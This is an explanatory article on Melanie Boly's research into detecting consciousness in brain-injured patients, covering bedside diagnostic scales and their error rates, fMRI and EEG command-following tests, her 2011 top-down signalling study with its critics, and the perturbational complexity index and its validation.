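# Melanie Boly's Work on Measuring Consciousness: Brain-Injured Patients, the Perturbational Complexity Index and Machines

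## Why behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness after brain injury

Melanie Boly is a neurologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studies what happens in the brain when people lose consciousness in sleep, under anaesthesia, during seizures or after severe injury. Her work repeatedly addresses the practical problem of how to tell whether someone is conscious when that person cannot say so. Doctors usually judge by behaviour. If a patient squeezes a hand on request or follows a moving mirror with the eyes, they conclude that the patient is conscious. If they see no such response, they tend to conclude that the patient is unconscious. This second conclusion is much less reliable, because an injury can destroy the ability to move or to understand speech while some experience survives.

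Boly earned her medical degree in 2005 and her doctorate in 2009 at the University of Liège in Belgium, according to the Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM). She worked for eleven years with Steven Laureys of Liège's Coma Science Group, helped Adrian Owen in Cambridge design tests for unresponsive patients, and finished a postdoctoral fellowship with Karl Friston at University College London in 2010, according to World Science Festival's *Mélanie Boly*. She then moved to Madison to join Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory (IIT). Her profile at the Center for Sleep and Consciousness also lists Marcello Massimini, a specialist in magnetic brain stimulation, among her mentors. She spends a quarter of her working time in the clinic as an epilepsy specialist.

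### The diagnoses and the bedside scale

Neurologists distinguish wakefulness from awareness. A person in a coma shows neither, and their eyes stay shut. A coma may last two to four weeks, according to *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation in Disorders of Consciousness*, a 2023 review. Some patients come out of it awake but with no behavioural sign of awareness, a condition called the vegetative state or unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. These patients open their eyes, sleep and wake, and have reflexes, but do nothing that looks deliberate.

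A patient in the minimally conscious state shows some purposeful behaviour, though it comes and goes and does not amount to communication. The patient may follow an object with the eyes or reach towards a painful spot, and some patients obey a simple command. Locked-in syndrome can look much the same to a visitor, but the person is fully aware, almost wholly paralysed, and often able to communicate only through eye movements.

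The standard examination for sorting brain-injured patients is the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised. The examiner works through six subscales and adds up a score between 0 and 23, but the diagnosis rests on particular behaviours and not on the total. One sign on one subscale is enough to take a patient out of the vegetative category. The sign has to recur: a response to a spoken command, for example, counts only if the examiner sees it on three trials out of four. Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, applied these cut-offs:

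| Subscale | Vegetative state (all must hold) | Minimally conscious state (any one is enough) | Emerged from it (either is enough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory | 0–2 | 3–4 | |
| Visual | 0–1 | 2–5 | |
| Motor | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6 |
| Oromotor/verbal | 0–2 | 3 | |
| Communication | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Arousal | 0–2 | | |

A motor score of 6 means that the patient uses familiar objects properly, and a communication score of 2 means that the patient answers yes-or-no questions accurately. The scale has no category for locked-in syndrome. A locked-in patient who answers with eye movements may reach the top communication score, but can be diagnosed as vegetative if nobody notices those movements.

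The full examination takes 25 to 35 minutes, which is too long for repeated use on unstable patients. Bodien, Busl and colleagues (2025), in *Disorders of consciousness diagnosis, interventions, and prognostication for the intensivist*, note that intensive care units rarely use it. Nearly all of them rely on the quicker Glasgow Coma Scale, which does not test whether the patient's eyes follow anything.

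### How often the bedside diagnosis errs

That omission matters because staff miss eye movements more often than any other sign. Schnakers and her team compared the consensus of ward staff on 103 Belgian patients with one examination on the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised. Boly was one of the paper's eight authors and helped draft it. Staff had agreed that 44 patients were vegetative. On the scale, 18 of the 44 (41%) were minimally conscious, and in 8 of those 18 the overlooked sign was a purposeful eye movement. The examiners knew the staff's diagnosis before they began, which may have inflated the figure.

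A single examination can also miss signs of consciousness. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus*, examined patients in China at least five times within a week. Doctors had considered 89 of the patients vegetative. The first examination found 22 of them (24.7%) minimally conscious, and by the end of the week the number had risen to 34 (38.2%). Part of the rise comes from the method, since the team kept each patient's best result and further tests could only raise a diagnosis. But these patients' responsiveness does fluctuate, sometimes within minutes, and a doctor who visits once may come when a patient is less responsive. *Optimizing Neurobehavioral Assessment for Patients with Disorders of Consciousness* (2025) still gives a misdiagnosis rate of about 40%, though it takes the number from earlier studies.

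The diagnosis affects treatment. In 2008 Boly led a brain-imaging study of pain, which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence that minimally conscious patients can feel pain and may need painkillers. Minimally conscious patients also have a better outlook than vegetative ones, which may influence families deciding whether to continue life support. Bodien and colleagues report that 30% to 80% of decisions to withdraw life support, depending on the study, are made within the first 72 hours.

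### The 2006 imagery case

All these error rates come from comparing a casual reading of behaviour with a careful one, so they leave out patients who are conscious but show no sign of it in their behaviour. In 2006 Owen, Boly and four colleagues described such a patient in *Science*, a woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative after a car accident. The team placed her in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. They asked her at some times to imagine playing tennis, which engages areas that plan movement, and at others to imagine walking through her house, which engages areas used for finding the way. Her brain activity changed with the instruction, in the same pattern that healthy people show.

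Boly then led a test of the method. She and her colleagues gave the two tasks to 24 healthy volunteers and could correctly tell from the scans which task a volunteer was performing (Bownds 2007, relaying a report in *Nature*). This made it reasonable to read the patient's scans in the same way, but the test could not show how many conscious patients with brain damage would produce a readable pattern.

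Critics asked whether the word "tennis" might trigger the brain activity automatically, without conscious understanding. Owen, Coleman, Boly and colleagues replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that further data and the imaging literature ruled this out, and that awareness remained the simplest explanation. The design of later tests supports their reply, because patients now have to keep up the mental task for several minutes, and a reflex to a single word would be unlikely to last that long.

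The Psychologist quotes Lionel Naccache, a neuroscientist at the French research institute INSERM, warning against generalising from a patient with relatively few brain lesions to the majority, whose damage is massive. He was right, because one case proves that an unresponsive patient can be conscious but does not show how often this happens. Naccache also asked why a conscious woman with intact motor pathways did not move. Research on other patients later gave a partial answer. Jan Claassen's group at Columbia University found evidence that communication had broken down between the regions that handle higher cognition and those that control the muscles, according to Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026).

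### How common hidden command-following is, and whom the tests miss

Researchers call it cognitive motor dissociation when a patient follows no commands at the bedside but brain recordings show a response to them. Besides fMRI, they use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the tiny voltage changes that large groups of neurons produce when they are active together. EEG tracks these changes by the millisecond but locates their source only roughly. It is also cheap and can be used at the bedside.

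The largest single study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), pooled data on 353 patients from six centres. Of the 241 who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them on fMRI, EEG or both. About half of the 60 already had a diagnosis of minimally conscious state, because they tracked objects or showed some other purposeful behaviour short of obeying a command. The published percentages imply a lower rate among patients in a coma or vegetative state, roughly 28 of 140, or one in five.

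The same team tested 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside. Only 43 of them (38%) passed, so the scans and recordings missed most of the patients who visibly had the ability the test was meant to detect.

A conscious patient can fail these tests for several reasons. The patient has to hear the instruction, understand it, remember it and sustain the mental effort far longer than it takes to squeeze a hand. Someone who has lost language to the injury will fail, however vivid their experience, and someone who is sedated or drowsy may fail too. Researchers also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid declaring an unconscious patient conscious, which means they miss some patients who are conscious. Even among healthy volunteers, between 70% and 100% passed, depending on the centre. fMRI and EEG results agreed hardly more often than expected by chance.

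Boly (2026) also gives an anatomical reason in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*. Many patients who show some purposeful behaviour but cannot communicate have severe damage to the frontal areas that support attention and working memory, while the rear and central parts of the cortex, where she thinks experience arises, are largely spared. Other researchers dispute her view of where experience arises, but if she is right, such a patient could see and feel a great deal and still be unable to keep in mind an instruction to imagine playing tennis.

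So a failed test is weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. Suppose that 40 in every 100 patients can follow commands mentally, and that a test detects 38% of them and gives no false positives. About 15 patients pass. Of the 85 who fail, about 25 can follow commands. Failing the test lowers the probability that a patient can follow commands from 40% to 29%, which is hardly enough to base a grave decision on. The detection rate in patients who don't respond at the bedside is unknown and may be lower, since the 38% comes from people well enough to respond.

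Estimates of how common the condition is vary with the method. Bodien and colleagues, reporting the views of 18 experts in 2025, give a rate of 15–25% among patients who do not follow commands. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young combined studies that used an active task and found a rate of 31.5%. Their rate falls when researchers set stricter criteria and rises when they record a patient's EEG more often, so some of the variation comes from how researchers test. In the six-centre study, the rate ranged from 2% at one site to 45% at another, and the long-term patients had all survived and reached a specialised hospital. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of between one in six and one in three.

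In October 2026 Claassen's group reported a step from detection towards communication. They asked 41 unresponsive intensive-care patients to raise or lower a tone by trying to open and close a hand while a computer read their EEG. About one in three managed it within days of the injury, according to Healthcare in Europe.

### Looking for consciousness without a task

Every method described so far needs the patient's cooperation. A measure that didn't would also work for people who cannot understand speech or sustain attention, but researchers would have to decide what to look for in the brain. The amount of brain activity is not a reliable sign of consciousness. Boly points out that during some generalised seizures, neurons across wide areas fire more than usual while the person is unconscious.

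IIT offers an answer that starts from experience itself. Its proponents hold that every experience has certain properties, two of which matter most here. An experience is unified, so someone reading in a sunlit room has a single experience of both the page and the light, and cannot split it into two that carry on separately. It is also specific, in that it differs from the enormous number of other experiences the same person could have had. IIT requires the physical basis of experience to match. Its parts must affect one another so that they work as a whole (integration), and it must be capable of a great many different states (differentiation). A million unconnected cells would have many possible states but no integration. If the cells could only fire in step, they would act as a whole but lack differentiation, because they would have very few possible states. The theory assumes that what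 the physical basis must be like can be inferred from how experience feels, and the same reasoning leads its proponents to deny that ordinary computers are conscious.

Researchers can look for both properties by combining transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) with EEG, a method called TMS-EEG. They hold a coil against the patient's head and send a brief magnetic pulse through the skull. The pulse induces a small electric current in the cortex underneath, which makes neurons there fire, and EEG electrodes record how the rest of the brain responds. The patient does not have to hear, understand or do anything. If distant areas respond, the stimulated area can evidently influence them, which is a sign of integration. Differences between their responses point to differentiation.

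According to Boly, the brain's response lasts long, spreads widely and varies from place to place in people who are awake or dreaming, but in deep sleep and under several anaesthetics it stays local, dies away quickly and looks much the same each time. The perturbational complexity index, which came out of this work, expresses that contrast as a number. Before the index existed, Boly had studied the brain's internal organisation in another way, in a 2011 experiment on how signals travel between brain areas in vegetative patients.

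## The 2011 experiment on top-down signals in the vegetative state

Boly and nine colleagues published the experiment in *Science* in May 2011, with Boly as first and corresponding author. Frontal and parietal areas of the cortex become active when people consciously perceive something, but some of these areas also respond to stimuli that people do not notice. Activity there is therefore a poor sign of consciousness, and the team suspected that the direction in which signals travel would be a better one.

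Forward connections carry signals from sensory areas up to higher ones, and backward connections carry signals back down. Earlier modelling suggested that forward connections alone can produce the early part of the brain's response to a sound, while the later part depends on backward connections. In healthy people, the later part also accompanies conscious perception. The team predicted that late responses and backward connections would both weaken as the level of consciousness fell.

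### Tones and the mismatch response

The researchers played tones to 22 healthy people, 13 minimally conscious patients and 8 vegetative patients and recorded their EEG with 60 electrodes. Each tone repeated several times before a different one replaced it. The first tone of each new run was the "deviant", and by its eleventh repetition the same tone had become the "standard". Because the deviant and standard were physically identical, any difference in the brain's response had to come from some trace of the earlier tones.

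In recordings averaged over many presentations, a deviant tone normally evokes an extra negative voltage, called the mismatch negativity or mismatch response, even when the listener pays no attention. Many researchers interpret it as a prediction error, according to the 2019 review *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States*, because repetition sets up an expectation that the new tone violates. Since the response is automatic, finding it in a patient does not prove that the patient is conscious. Boly's team wanted to know whether its size and timing changed with the level of consciousness. Earlier studies of sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury disagreed on this.

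In healthy people, the mismatch response peaked 170 milliseconds after the tone began. An even clearer difference peaked at 250 milliseconds, as part of a later wave called the P3. The minimally conscious group had a mismatch peak at 175 milliseconds. In the vegetative group, the team found only an early difference, at the back of the head at 55 milliseconds. Across the three groups, the difference between responses to deviant and standard tones varied with the level of consciousness at 115, 175, 265 and 395 milliseconds. The team kept all the patients equally awake during the recording, so drowsiness is unlikely to explain the results.

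### Eleven wiring diagrams

Scalp voltages do not show which brain area influences which, so the team used dynamic causal modelling, a method from Friston's group in London, to infer this. Garrido, Kilner and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamic causal modelling of evoked potentials*, describe the method as an attempt to explain the brain's response by a network of interacting cortical areas, and differences between responses by changes in how strongly those areas are coupled.

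The researcher first draws a diagram of which brain areas connect to which. Equations describe the average activity of the neurons in each area and how it drives activity in the others, and a model of the head converts this activity into predicted voltages at the electrodes. A computer then adjusts the connection strengths until the predictions come close to the recording. "Strength" here means how much activity in one area changes activity in another, not the number of nerve fibres between them.

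A diagram with more connections will usually fit better, so fit alone cannot decide between diagrams. The method compares their model evidence instead:

p(y | m) = ∫ p(y | θ, m) p(θ | m) dθ

In this formula, y is the recording, m is the diagram and θ represents its connection strengths. The evidence is the probability of the recording, averaged over all the connection strengths that seemed plausible beforehand. Adding a connection raises the evidence only if the better fit outweighs the added flexibility.

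The team compared 11 diagrams. The smallest contained only the left and right primary auditory cortex, where signals from the ears arrive. Others added the superior temporal cortex, a higher auditory area, and the largest also included a frontal area. Some diagrams had no connections between areas, some had only forward connections, and some had both forward and backward connections. In each of the three groups of participants, the family of diagrams that did best had a frontal area and connections in both directions. Across all participants, the best single diagram was number 11, which had every connection.

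The researchers then compared the connection strengths from diagram 11 across the groups. Only the backward connection from frontal to superior temporal cortex differed significantly (P = 0.012 after correction for the number of connections tested). It was weaker in vegetative patients than in healthy people (P = 0.002) or minimally conscious patients (P = 0.001), and those two groups did not differ significantly from each other. "The bottleneck, if you will, is the top-down connection," Boly told Science News, in *Gravely damaged brains have 'bottleneck'* (2011). Friston's explanation was that the frontal cortex normally sends its expectations down to the sensory areas. If a vegetative patient's brain cannot do this, sounds still reach it, but it has no prediction to compare them with.

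### The critics and the reply

Within months, King and colleagues (2011) argued in *Comment on "Preserved feedforward but impaired top-down processes in the vegetative state"* that the data contained several inconsistencies and that supporting the conclusions would require better recordings, source reconstruction and statistics. The critics included Tristan Bekinschtein and Stanislas Dehaene, who had designed their own sound tests for such patients. Boly, Garrido and colleagues (2011) answered point by point in *Response to Comment on "Preserved Feedforward But Impaired Top-Down Processes"*.

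One objection was that eight vegetative patients were too few. The reply was that an effect that needed 50 patients to detect would probably be too small to help with diagnosis, and that finding a common fault in patients with such varied injuries made the result more general. The reply is partly right, since a small sample does not make a valid test produce more false positives. But small studies that reach significance tend to overstate the size of the effect, and eight people cannot represent every way of entering the vegetative state. Some of the patients may also have been conscious. If about one in five such patients can follow commands in a scanner, as the six-centre study suggests, a group of eight would contain one or two. Including them would more likely make a real difference harder to detect than create a false one.

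King's group also pointed out that the data did not reproduce the classical mismatch response. Boly and colleagues replied that earlier studies had found one in only about 10% to 25% of vegetative patients, so its absence did not mean the data were poor. *Preserved oscillatory response but lack of mismatch negativity* (2011), an independent study, supports them. It detected the response in 2 of 16 vegetative patients and in only 11 of 15 healthy people, so testing individuals can easily miss it. Boly's group also suggested that different sounds may explain why the two groups' recordings looked different. Rutiku and colleagues (2024) later found some support for this. They tested the same healthy volunteers with two designs, and the size and timing of the response in one did not correlate with those in the other.

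The argument about data quality is harder to settle. The one vegetative patient whose reconstructed signals appeared in the original report had unusually large responses, and the frontal response was larger to the standard than to the deviant, the opposite of what would be expected. The reply showed that the raw scalp recording had the same two oddities, so the reconstruction was faithful to the recording, but the recording itself could still have been contaminated. The reply argued that pure noise would not have produced significant differences between groups. That rules out random noise, but not a disturbance that affects one group more than another, such as muscle activity that is more common in patients.

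The critics doubted that source reconstruction could correctly locate the areas producing the signals. Boly and colleagues cited work in which the method separated neighbouring sources, and a study that found 64 electrodes as accurate as a larger set. They added that the comparison of diagrams had favoured five areas. But that comparison could only pick the best of the 11 diagrams, and all of them would be wrong if the true network included an area that none of them contained.

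### How far "preserved" holds

The original title described feedforward processes as "preserved". In their reply, Boly and her colleagues concede that the tests of connection strength cannot support that word, writing "we can say nothing about the forward connections". A significance test can provide evidence of a difference, but when it finds none, the connection may be normal or may have damage that a sample of eight patients is too small to reveal.

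Showing that the damage is selective requires a further test of whether the backward connection is *more* impaired than the forward one. Suppose, with invented figures, that vegetative patients keep 40% of normal backward strength and 60% of normal forward strength. The backward loss might be statistically significant and the forward loss not, even if the data did not show that the two losses differed. Boly and colleagues ran this test for their reply, comparing the forward–backward difference in vegetative patients with that in healthy people. The result was not significant, but with so few patients, that does not show that the two directions were equally damaged.

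The remaining evidence is the comparison of diagrams. Boly's team inferred that signals must reach the frontal cortex, because diagrams without a frontal area explained the responses less well. In the vegetative patients alone, diagram 9, which keeps the forward connection to the frontal area but drops the backward one, beat the fully connected diagram 11 with 80% confidence. This modestly supports the team's main idea, but it seems to conflict with the original finding that diagrams with connections in both directions did best in vegetative patients too. Both results can hold, since the original finding compares whole families of diagrams and the other result compares two members, but the conclusion depends heavily on which comparison one makes.

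The forward connection was probably still there in vegetative patients, but nobody knows whether it was working normally. According to the reply, forward and backward connections probably both matter for consciousness, and any one patient may have more widespread damage.

### Later evidence

A replication would have to fit the same kind of diagrams to recordings from new patients. Boly and her colleagues offered to help others do this with different sound tests. Studies that only record the mismatch response are a weaker check because they can confirm that late responses are missing but can't show which connection has failed.

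One such study fits the 2011 result poorly. In *Assessment of mismatch negativity and P300 response in patients with disorders of consciousness*, Wang, Wu and colleagues traced the mismatch response and the P3 to the frontal lobe in healthy people but to the temporal lobe in both vegetative and minimally conscious patients. In Boly's experiment, the minimally conscious group resembled the healthy group. The methods differ too much to call this a failed replication, because locating the source of a response does not show which way signals travel. Still, it is some reason to doubt that frontal feedback separates the two groups of patients as clearly as the 2011 figures suggest.

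The original report also proposed the method as a possible bedside test. John Whyte, a rehabilitation researcher who was not involved, asked in Science News whether the patterns stay the same from hour to hour and day to day. An average difference between groups does not settle that question, and it reveals little about a single patient. The perturbational complexity index later did better at assessing individuals.

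### From the front of the cortex to the back

In 2011 Boly and her co-authors concluded that consciousness probably requires signals to pass back and forth between higher cortical areas, including the frontal cortex. They rejected the view that such exchanges within the sensory cortex are enough. In *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back*, Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) argued that the prefrontal cortex is not necessary for consciousness and that the contents of experience depend mainly on temporal, parietal and occipital areas, which they call a "posterior hot zone". Boly repeated in a 2026 paper that the prefrontal cortex is not required. Neither paper cites the 2011 experiment.

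Much of the argument rests on people who lost large parts of their frontal lobes. Surgeons removed most of both lobes from Patient A, who later toured a neurological institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists. For more than an hour, none of them noticed anything unusual. A young man who fell on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes later married, raised two children and worked. The review contrasts these cases with damage further back in the brain. Among patients still vegetative a year after a head injury, 98% had lesions in the rear of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Frontal lesions were present in about half of vegetative patients early on and did not predict who would recover.

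The surgical cases are strong evidence, because a person who walks and talks without most of the frontal lobes is plainly conscious. The callosal lesions are weaker evidence, because they are also a sign of a violent injury that tears fibres throughout the brain, so they do not single out the rear cortex as the part that matters.

The 2017 review also reinterprets the late responses that had seemed so informative in 2011. In several vision experiments, the P3 appeared only when a stimulus was relevant to the task, and was absent when it was irrelevant, even though people had experienced it. On this reading, a missing P3 in a vegetative patient may mean that the patient did not make use of a sound, and does not show whether the patient heard it.

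Other researchers hold that the frontal cortex does contribute to consciousness. In a companion paper to the 2017 review, Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau argued against dismissing it because of a few negative findings. *Frontal and parietal lobes play crucial roles in understanding the disorder of consciousness*, a 2023 review, describes a middle position, that consciousness requires a few key frontal structures but not most frontal tissue. The surgical cases cannot rule this out, because patient A kept some frontal areas, including the one that supports speech. Boly and colleagues acknowledge that some frontal regions may contribute particular experiences, such as feelings of reflection or value.

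If people remain conscious without most of their prefrontal cortex, the strong claim of 2011 is wrong, because feedback from that region cannot be generally necessary for consciousness. The 2011 measurements could still be right, because they allow other explanations. The 2011 team acknowledged that they could not tell whether the weak feedback was a cause or a consequence of whatever had gone wrong. The connection in question also ends in the superior temporal cortex, which the 2017 review counts as part of the back of the cortex. If damage there leaves neurons unable to respond, the model may show a weak connection from the front even though the fault is in the temporal cortex. The 2011 team found no significant difference in the connections within the temporal cortex, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but a null result from eight patients is as inconclusive here as it was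 for the forward connections.

Boly now says that many patients who respond but cannot communicate have severe prefrontal damage, yet the minimally conscious group in the 2011 experiment had near-normal feedback from the frontal cortex. The patients may have differed, or the 2011 group may have had a loss of feedback that 13 patients were too few to reveal.

Boly's view of the anatomy changed more than her theoretical views. In the 2011 report, she and her colleagues already used integrated information theory to explain why exchanges between higher areas should matter. In 2026 Boly uses the same theory to argue for the back of the cortex, whose dense, overlapping connections should yield more integrated information than the more modular wiring of the prefrontal cortex. The theory could accommodate both views, which suggests that its general principles did not settle where in the brain to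 look in 2011.

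## The perturbational complexity index and its tests

Adenauer Casali and Marcello Massimini, then both at the University of Milan, conceived and designed the perturbational complexity index (PCI). *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) presented the index and its first tests. Boly, the fourth of eleven authors, helped run the experiments with brain-injured patients and with the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. She also helped analyse the data, but she did not design the index or write the paper.

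Earlier TMS-EEG experiments had shown a contrast between waking and deep sleep but gave no common scale for comparing people and conditions. Casali's team wanted a number that would work for a single patient. In their view, dynamic causal modelling, which Boly had used in 2011, could separate groups but was less reliable for individuals.

### From a magnetic pulse to a number

In a typical session, researchers send 150 to 250 pulses to the same spot on the cortex while 60 electrodes record the EEG. They average the responses, so that activity unrelated to the pulse largely cancels out, and keep the first 300 milliseconds. They then use a model of the head to estimate how active each small patch of cortex was at each moment. In a table with a row for each patch and a column for each moment, they enter a 1 where the activity clearly exceeds what chance would produce and a 0 everywhere else.

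The next step is to measure how well the table compresses, using the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which is related to the methods that shrink computer files. The algorithm reads the ones and zeros in order and cuts them into pieces. Each piece ends at the first digit that stops it from being a copy of something earlier in the sequence. The sequence 0101010101010 needs three pieces: 0, 1, and a remainder that repeats what came before. The sequence 0001101001000 is just as long but needs five: 0, 001, 10, 100 and 1000.

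The number of pieces, or patterns, also depends on the size of the table and the proportion of ones in it. The researchers correct for both:

PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Here c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the table and p is the proportion of ones. H is the source entropy, which measures how unpredictable a single entry is when only p is known. It is 1 when half the entries are ones and 0 when all entries are the same. A large random table would contain about L · H / log₂(L) patterns, and PCI is c divided by this maximum.

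Two invented tables each have 10,000 entries, 20% of them ones, and differ only in how the entries are arranged. For both, H is 0.72 and the ceiling is about 543 patterns. If the algorithm finds 299 patterns in the first table, its PCI is 0.55, a typical value for someone awake. If it finds 125 in the second, its PCI is 0.23, which is typical of deep sleep.

A local response scores low because its ones sit together in a few rows, leaving long runs of zeros that compress well. A response that spreads everywhere in the same form also scores low, because the rows are nearly identical. One volunteer scored 0.51 awake and showed both kinds of response in deep sleep. The same pulse then produced a brief local response, while a stronger pulse set off a slow wave across much of the cortex. The two sleep recordings scored 0.21 and 0.23.

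Averaging removes most random activity, which might otherwise be mistaken for consciousness because a random table would score highest. This is an advantage over measuring the complexity of ordinary EEG. However, averaging does not remove a muscle twitch that the pulse sets off each time. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an international expert review, describe muscle artefacts as particularly difficult to remove.

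### The first 52 people

Casali's team calculated the index for 32 healthy people and 20 patients:

| Condition | People | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Healthy, in deep sleep or under anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
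| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

The 24 people in the second row also appear in the first. In healthy people, the site and strength of the pulse made no significant difference, as long as the pulse produced a clear response. The locked-in patients scored as high as healthy people who were awake, which is good evidence that the index does not simply measure the ability to move.

The team also tested six volunteers under a lighter dose of propofol, which left them responding only to a loud voice or mild shaking. Their values ranged from 0.34 to 0.42, between those for waking and full anaesthesia. One sleeper scored 0.46 during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and reported a dream on waking.

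PCI perfectly separated the vegetative patients from the minimally conscious ones, but the gap was narrow, with a highest vegetative value of 0.31 and a lowest minimally conscious value of 0.32. Each group had only six patients. Data for 24 of the 52 people came from earlier studies. Several of those studies had already found the contrast that PCI quantifies, so finding it again in those people was not a demanding test. The authors called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for larger, independent samples.

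### Ketamine and dreaming without responding

The 2013 paper also listed ketamine as a future test. People given a full dose of this anaesthetic do not respond, but they often describe dreams afterwards. If the index only tracked responsiveness, it would drop with ketamine as it does with propofol.

Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, measured PCI in 18 healthy volunteers, six for each drug. Boly shared first authorship with Simone Sarasso. Mean PCI fell from 0.50 to 0.24 under propofol and from 0.47 to 0.17 under xenon. Under ketamine it was 0.44, close to the same volunteers' waking mean of 0.48. The lowest ketamine value, 0.35, was higher than any value under the other two drugs.

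Propofol and xenon lowered the index in different ways. Under propofol, the response faded quickly near the stimulated spot. Under xenon, it spread widely as one large, uniform wave. Afterwards, none of the 12 volunteers given these drugs could describe an experience, though one from the xenon group had a vague impression of feeling something just before waking. All six ketamine volunteers described long, vivid dreams.

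These results count strongly against the idea that PCI measures responsiveness. They are weaker evidence that it tracks experience, because everyone who dreamed had taken ketamine and everyone who reported nothing had taken one of the other two drugs. Ketamine acts on the brain differently, and that alone might keep the brain's response complex. Comparing dreamers with non-dreamers under the same drug would separate the two explanations.

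The reports may also be incomplete. Sarasso's team acknowledged that people can forget dreams or invent them on waking, but thought it unlikely that all 12 had forgotten. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021) gives some reason for caution. In that study, researchers woke volunteers who were asleep or had become unresponsive under the sedatives propofol or dexmedetomidine, and interviewed them immediately. Most described experiences they had been having. The volunteers in Sarasso's 2015 study were too deeply anaesthetised to be roused, which may explain the difference. But if some of them dreamed and forgot, they were conscious despite their low scores.

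### A cut-off and its use on patients

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues set out to find a cut-off on the index that doctors could apply to patients. Boly was the tenth of 19 authors. The team first measured 150 healthy volunteers and brain-injured people able to communicate, all of whom could say, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 sorted all of them correctly. This result somewhat overstates the cut-off's accuracy, because the team chose it using the same people.

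They then applied it to 81 patients who could not communicate. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the procedure in Moscow with the same cut-off:

| Result | Casarotto and colleagues | Sinitsyn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious, above the cut-off | 36 of 38 | 11 of 12 |
| Vegetative, above the cut-off | 9 of 43 | 4 of 11 |
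| Vegetative, at or below the cut-off | 21 of 43 | 7 of 11 |
| Vegetative, no measurable response | 13 of 43 | 0 of 11 |

The last row needs a separate rule because the formula becomes unstable when the table is almost empty. If H is 0.08 or less, the researchers set PCI to zero. This happens when about 1% of the entries are ones, which is no more than false alarms would produce. Among the vegetative patients in the 2016 study, a PCI of zero was most common in those whose brains had been deprived of oxygen.

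Together the two studies detected 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients, or 94%. The active tests of command-following detected only 38% of patients who could visibly follow commands or speak. The Moscow result matters because the patients were new and the cut-off was already fixed. It was not wholly independent, since two of the 15 authors came from the Milan group and one of them, Silvia Casarotto, helped analyse the responses. Neither she nor her fellow analyst knew the patients' diagnoses.

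### What high and low values mean for a patient

The most important finding, and the hardest to interpret, is that 13 vegetative patients had high PCI values. They make up 24% of the vegetative patients in the two studies, close to the one in five who follow commands in a scanner or on EEG. The similar rates suggest that the two methods may identify the same patients, but do not show that they do. In 2013 Casali's team proposed measuring PCI in vegetative patients who respond to instructions in a scanner. High values would support the index. A high value in a patient who fails the scanner task would remain unexplained, because conscious people often fail it.

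No test can directly confirm that a silent patient is having an experience, so researchers have to calibrate PCI on people who can report and assume that the same cut-off holds for people who cannot. *Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021), a review from the Milan group, treats consciousness as present if a person reports an experience, at the time or later, or shows minimal but reliable behavioural signs, and as absent otherwise. This working definition is adequate for healthy sleepers, but it would class vegetative patients as unconscious before their PCI was measured, so the 2016 team left them out of the calibration.

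The index's rate of false positives in injured brains is unknown. The people who scored below the cut-off in the calibration group were asleep or anaesthetised, and nobody has a comparable group of awake, brain-injured patients who are known to be unconscious. Recovery offers indirect evidence, but the Moscow team could follow only three of its high-scoring vegetative patients for six months. One became minimally conscious and two did not improve. A patient can be conscious without recovering, so those two are only weak evidence against the index.

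A low PCI is more informative than a failed command test. Suppose again that 40 of 100 patients are conscious, and that PCI detects 94% of them and gives no false positives. About 38 patients score high. Two or three of the other 62 are conscious, so a low score reduces the probability of consciousness from 40% to about 4%. On similar assumptions, a failed command test reduced the probability of command-following only to 29%. But the 94% comes from patients who showed some purposeful behaviour, and the index may miss a larger share of those who show none.

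A pulse to a badly damaged area may produce no response even if the rest of the cortex works well, which could make the score too low. Researchers therefore use brain scans to aim the coil at intact tissue, and they test several sites and keep the highest score. Bone defects, drains and fatigue often make this difficult. In Moscow, 12 of the 24 patients received pulses at only one site, which the team acknowledged may have made some scores too low.

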